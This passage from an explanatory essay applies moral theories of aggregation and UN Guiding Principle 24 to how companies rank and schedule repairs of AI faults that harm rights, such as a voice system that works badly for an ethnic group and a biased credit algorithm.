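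Enough small harms can still outweigh a large one. With a weight of 2, A would come first again if it had more than 400,000 members, but on Voorhoeve's view its claims would still be irrelevant.

Under the priority view, how well off people are also matters, not just what the fault does to them. If the people in B were wealthy and the people in A very poor, the extra weight would go to A. Human rights assessments similarly count vulnerability as part of gravity. Kernell and Veiberg note that a biased credit decision is more severe for a poor person than for a wealthy one, who may be able to afford an appeal.

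The table compares the views when the team can repair only one fault, and either repair would work completely.

| View | A loses 1 point each, B loses 100 each | Both lose 100 points each |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all harms (Norcross) | A | A |
| Compare one person with another (Scanlon) | B | A, by the tie-breaking argument |
| Numbers don't count (Taurek) | B | Toss a coin |
| Add up only relevant claims (Voorhoeve) | B, if 1 point is too weak to count against 100 | A |
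| Add up, with more weight for the worse off (Parfit) | B, if the weight is above 1.5 | A, unless the weight is above 150 |

The choice of theory often makes no practical difference. With the original, unequal repairs, even simply adding up the harm prevented favours B. The theories lead to different choices only when the repair for the larger group would prevent more harm in total.

### How scope lets headcount back in

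Principle 24 is hard to place in this table because scope alone can make a harm severe, so a mild harm to a very large number of people can qualify. Suppose people in group A have to repeat their requests because a voice system works badly for their ethnic group, and this counts as discrimination. A manager could call A's harm severe because of its scope and B's severe because of its scale, or gravity. The rule doesn't specify how many extra people make up for a given difference in gravity.

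The UN guidance tells companies to focus on what would cause "the greatest harm to people". This could mean total harm, which would lead a follower of Norcross to choose A, or the worst harm to any one person, which would lead a follower of Scanlon to choose B. The emphasis on irreversible harms and on people at risk of marginalisation fits the second reading better. But a company that prefers to rank by numbers could still do so without ignoring the rule.

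Companies could remove much of this ambiguity by ranking harms first by gravity and irremediability, then using the number of people affected to choose between harms of similar gravity. This would be close to Voorhoeve's view and would keep Parfit's point that more people count for more when they each face the same loss.

### Who rates the gravity

Someone also has to decide which harms are grave. The teams in the workshops guessed, and BSR relied on professional judgement. But a team needs to know less to apply Principle 24 than to rank by total harm. It can put B first if it knows that losing a benefit payment is worse than repeating a request, without knowing how many times worse.

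Judging which harms are most severe can be difficult when they are of different kinds, such as a chatbot that insults a religion and one that gives poor medical advice in a minority language. Companies may also find it convenient to rate harms as mild if they would be expensive to fix. The United Nations advises companies to consult the people whose rights are at risk, where possible.

Governments have given companies little further help. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, an archived page, compares how 19 countries' plans for implementing the UN Principles address Principle 24. Only Norway's plan took it up, and it stressed that a company should explain the reasons for its priorities, which would at least let outsiders challenge a rating.

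### Mild harms at the back of the queue

Under the UN guidance, a company should address its most severe harms first, then the next most severe, and so on until it has addressed them all. A large company may never finish. If its team can repair ten faults every three months, and new products add ten severe faults in that time, the people in group A will wait indefinitely.

Small harms can also accumulate for one person. Someone affected by 150 different faults worth 1 point each is worse off than someone in group B, but a team that ranks each fault separately will put all 150 at the bottom. Kernell and Veiberg say harms can build on one another across connected systems. If a biased algorithm refuses someone credit, they may then find it harder to get insurance, and being uninsured may count against them when they apply for a job. Kernell and Veiberg want assessors to look at the combined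 effect on people, which would move some apparently mild faults up the list.

A strict order of severity can also go wrong because it ignores how long repairs take. Suppose each person in A loses 1 point a day and each person in B loses 100. A's repair takes one day, B's takes 250, and the team can work on only one at a time. If it starts with A, each person in B waits an extra day and loses another 100 points. If it starts with B, each person in A waits an extra 250 days and loses another 250 points. Even someone who refuses to add up harms across people should start with A, unless the extra day would do people in B irreversible harm.

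The United Nations asks companies to consider, before ranking harms, whether they can address several at once. A team could assign most of its engineers to the most severe faults and one to quick repairs, so that people with minor problems don't have to wait until every serious one is fixed.
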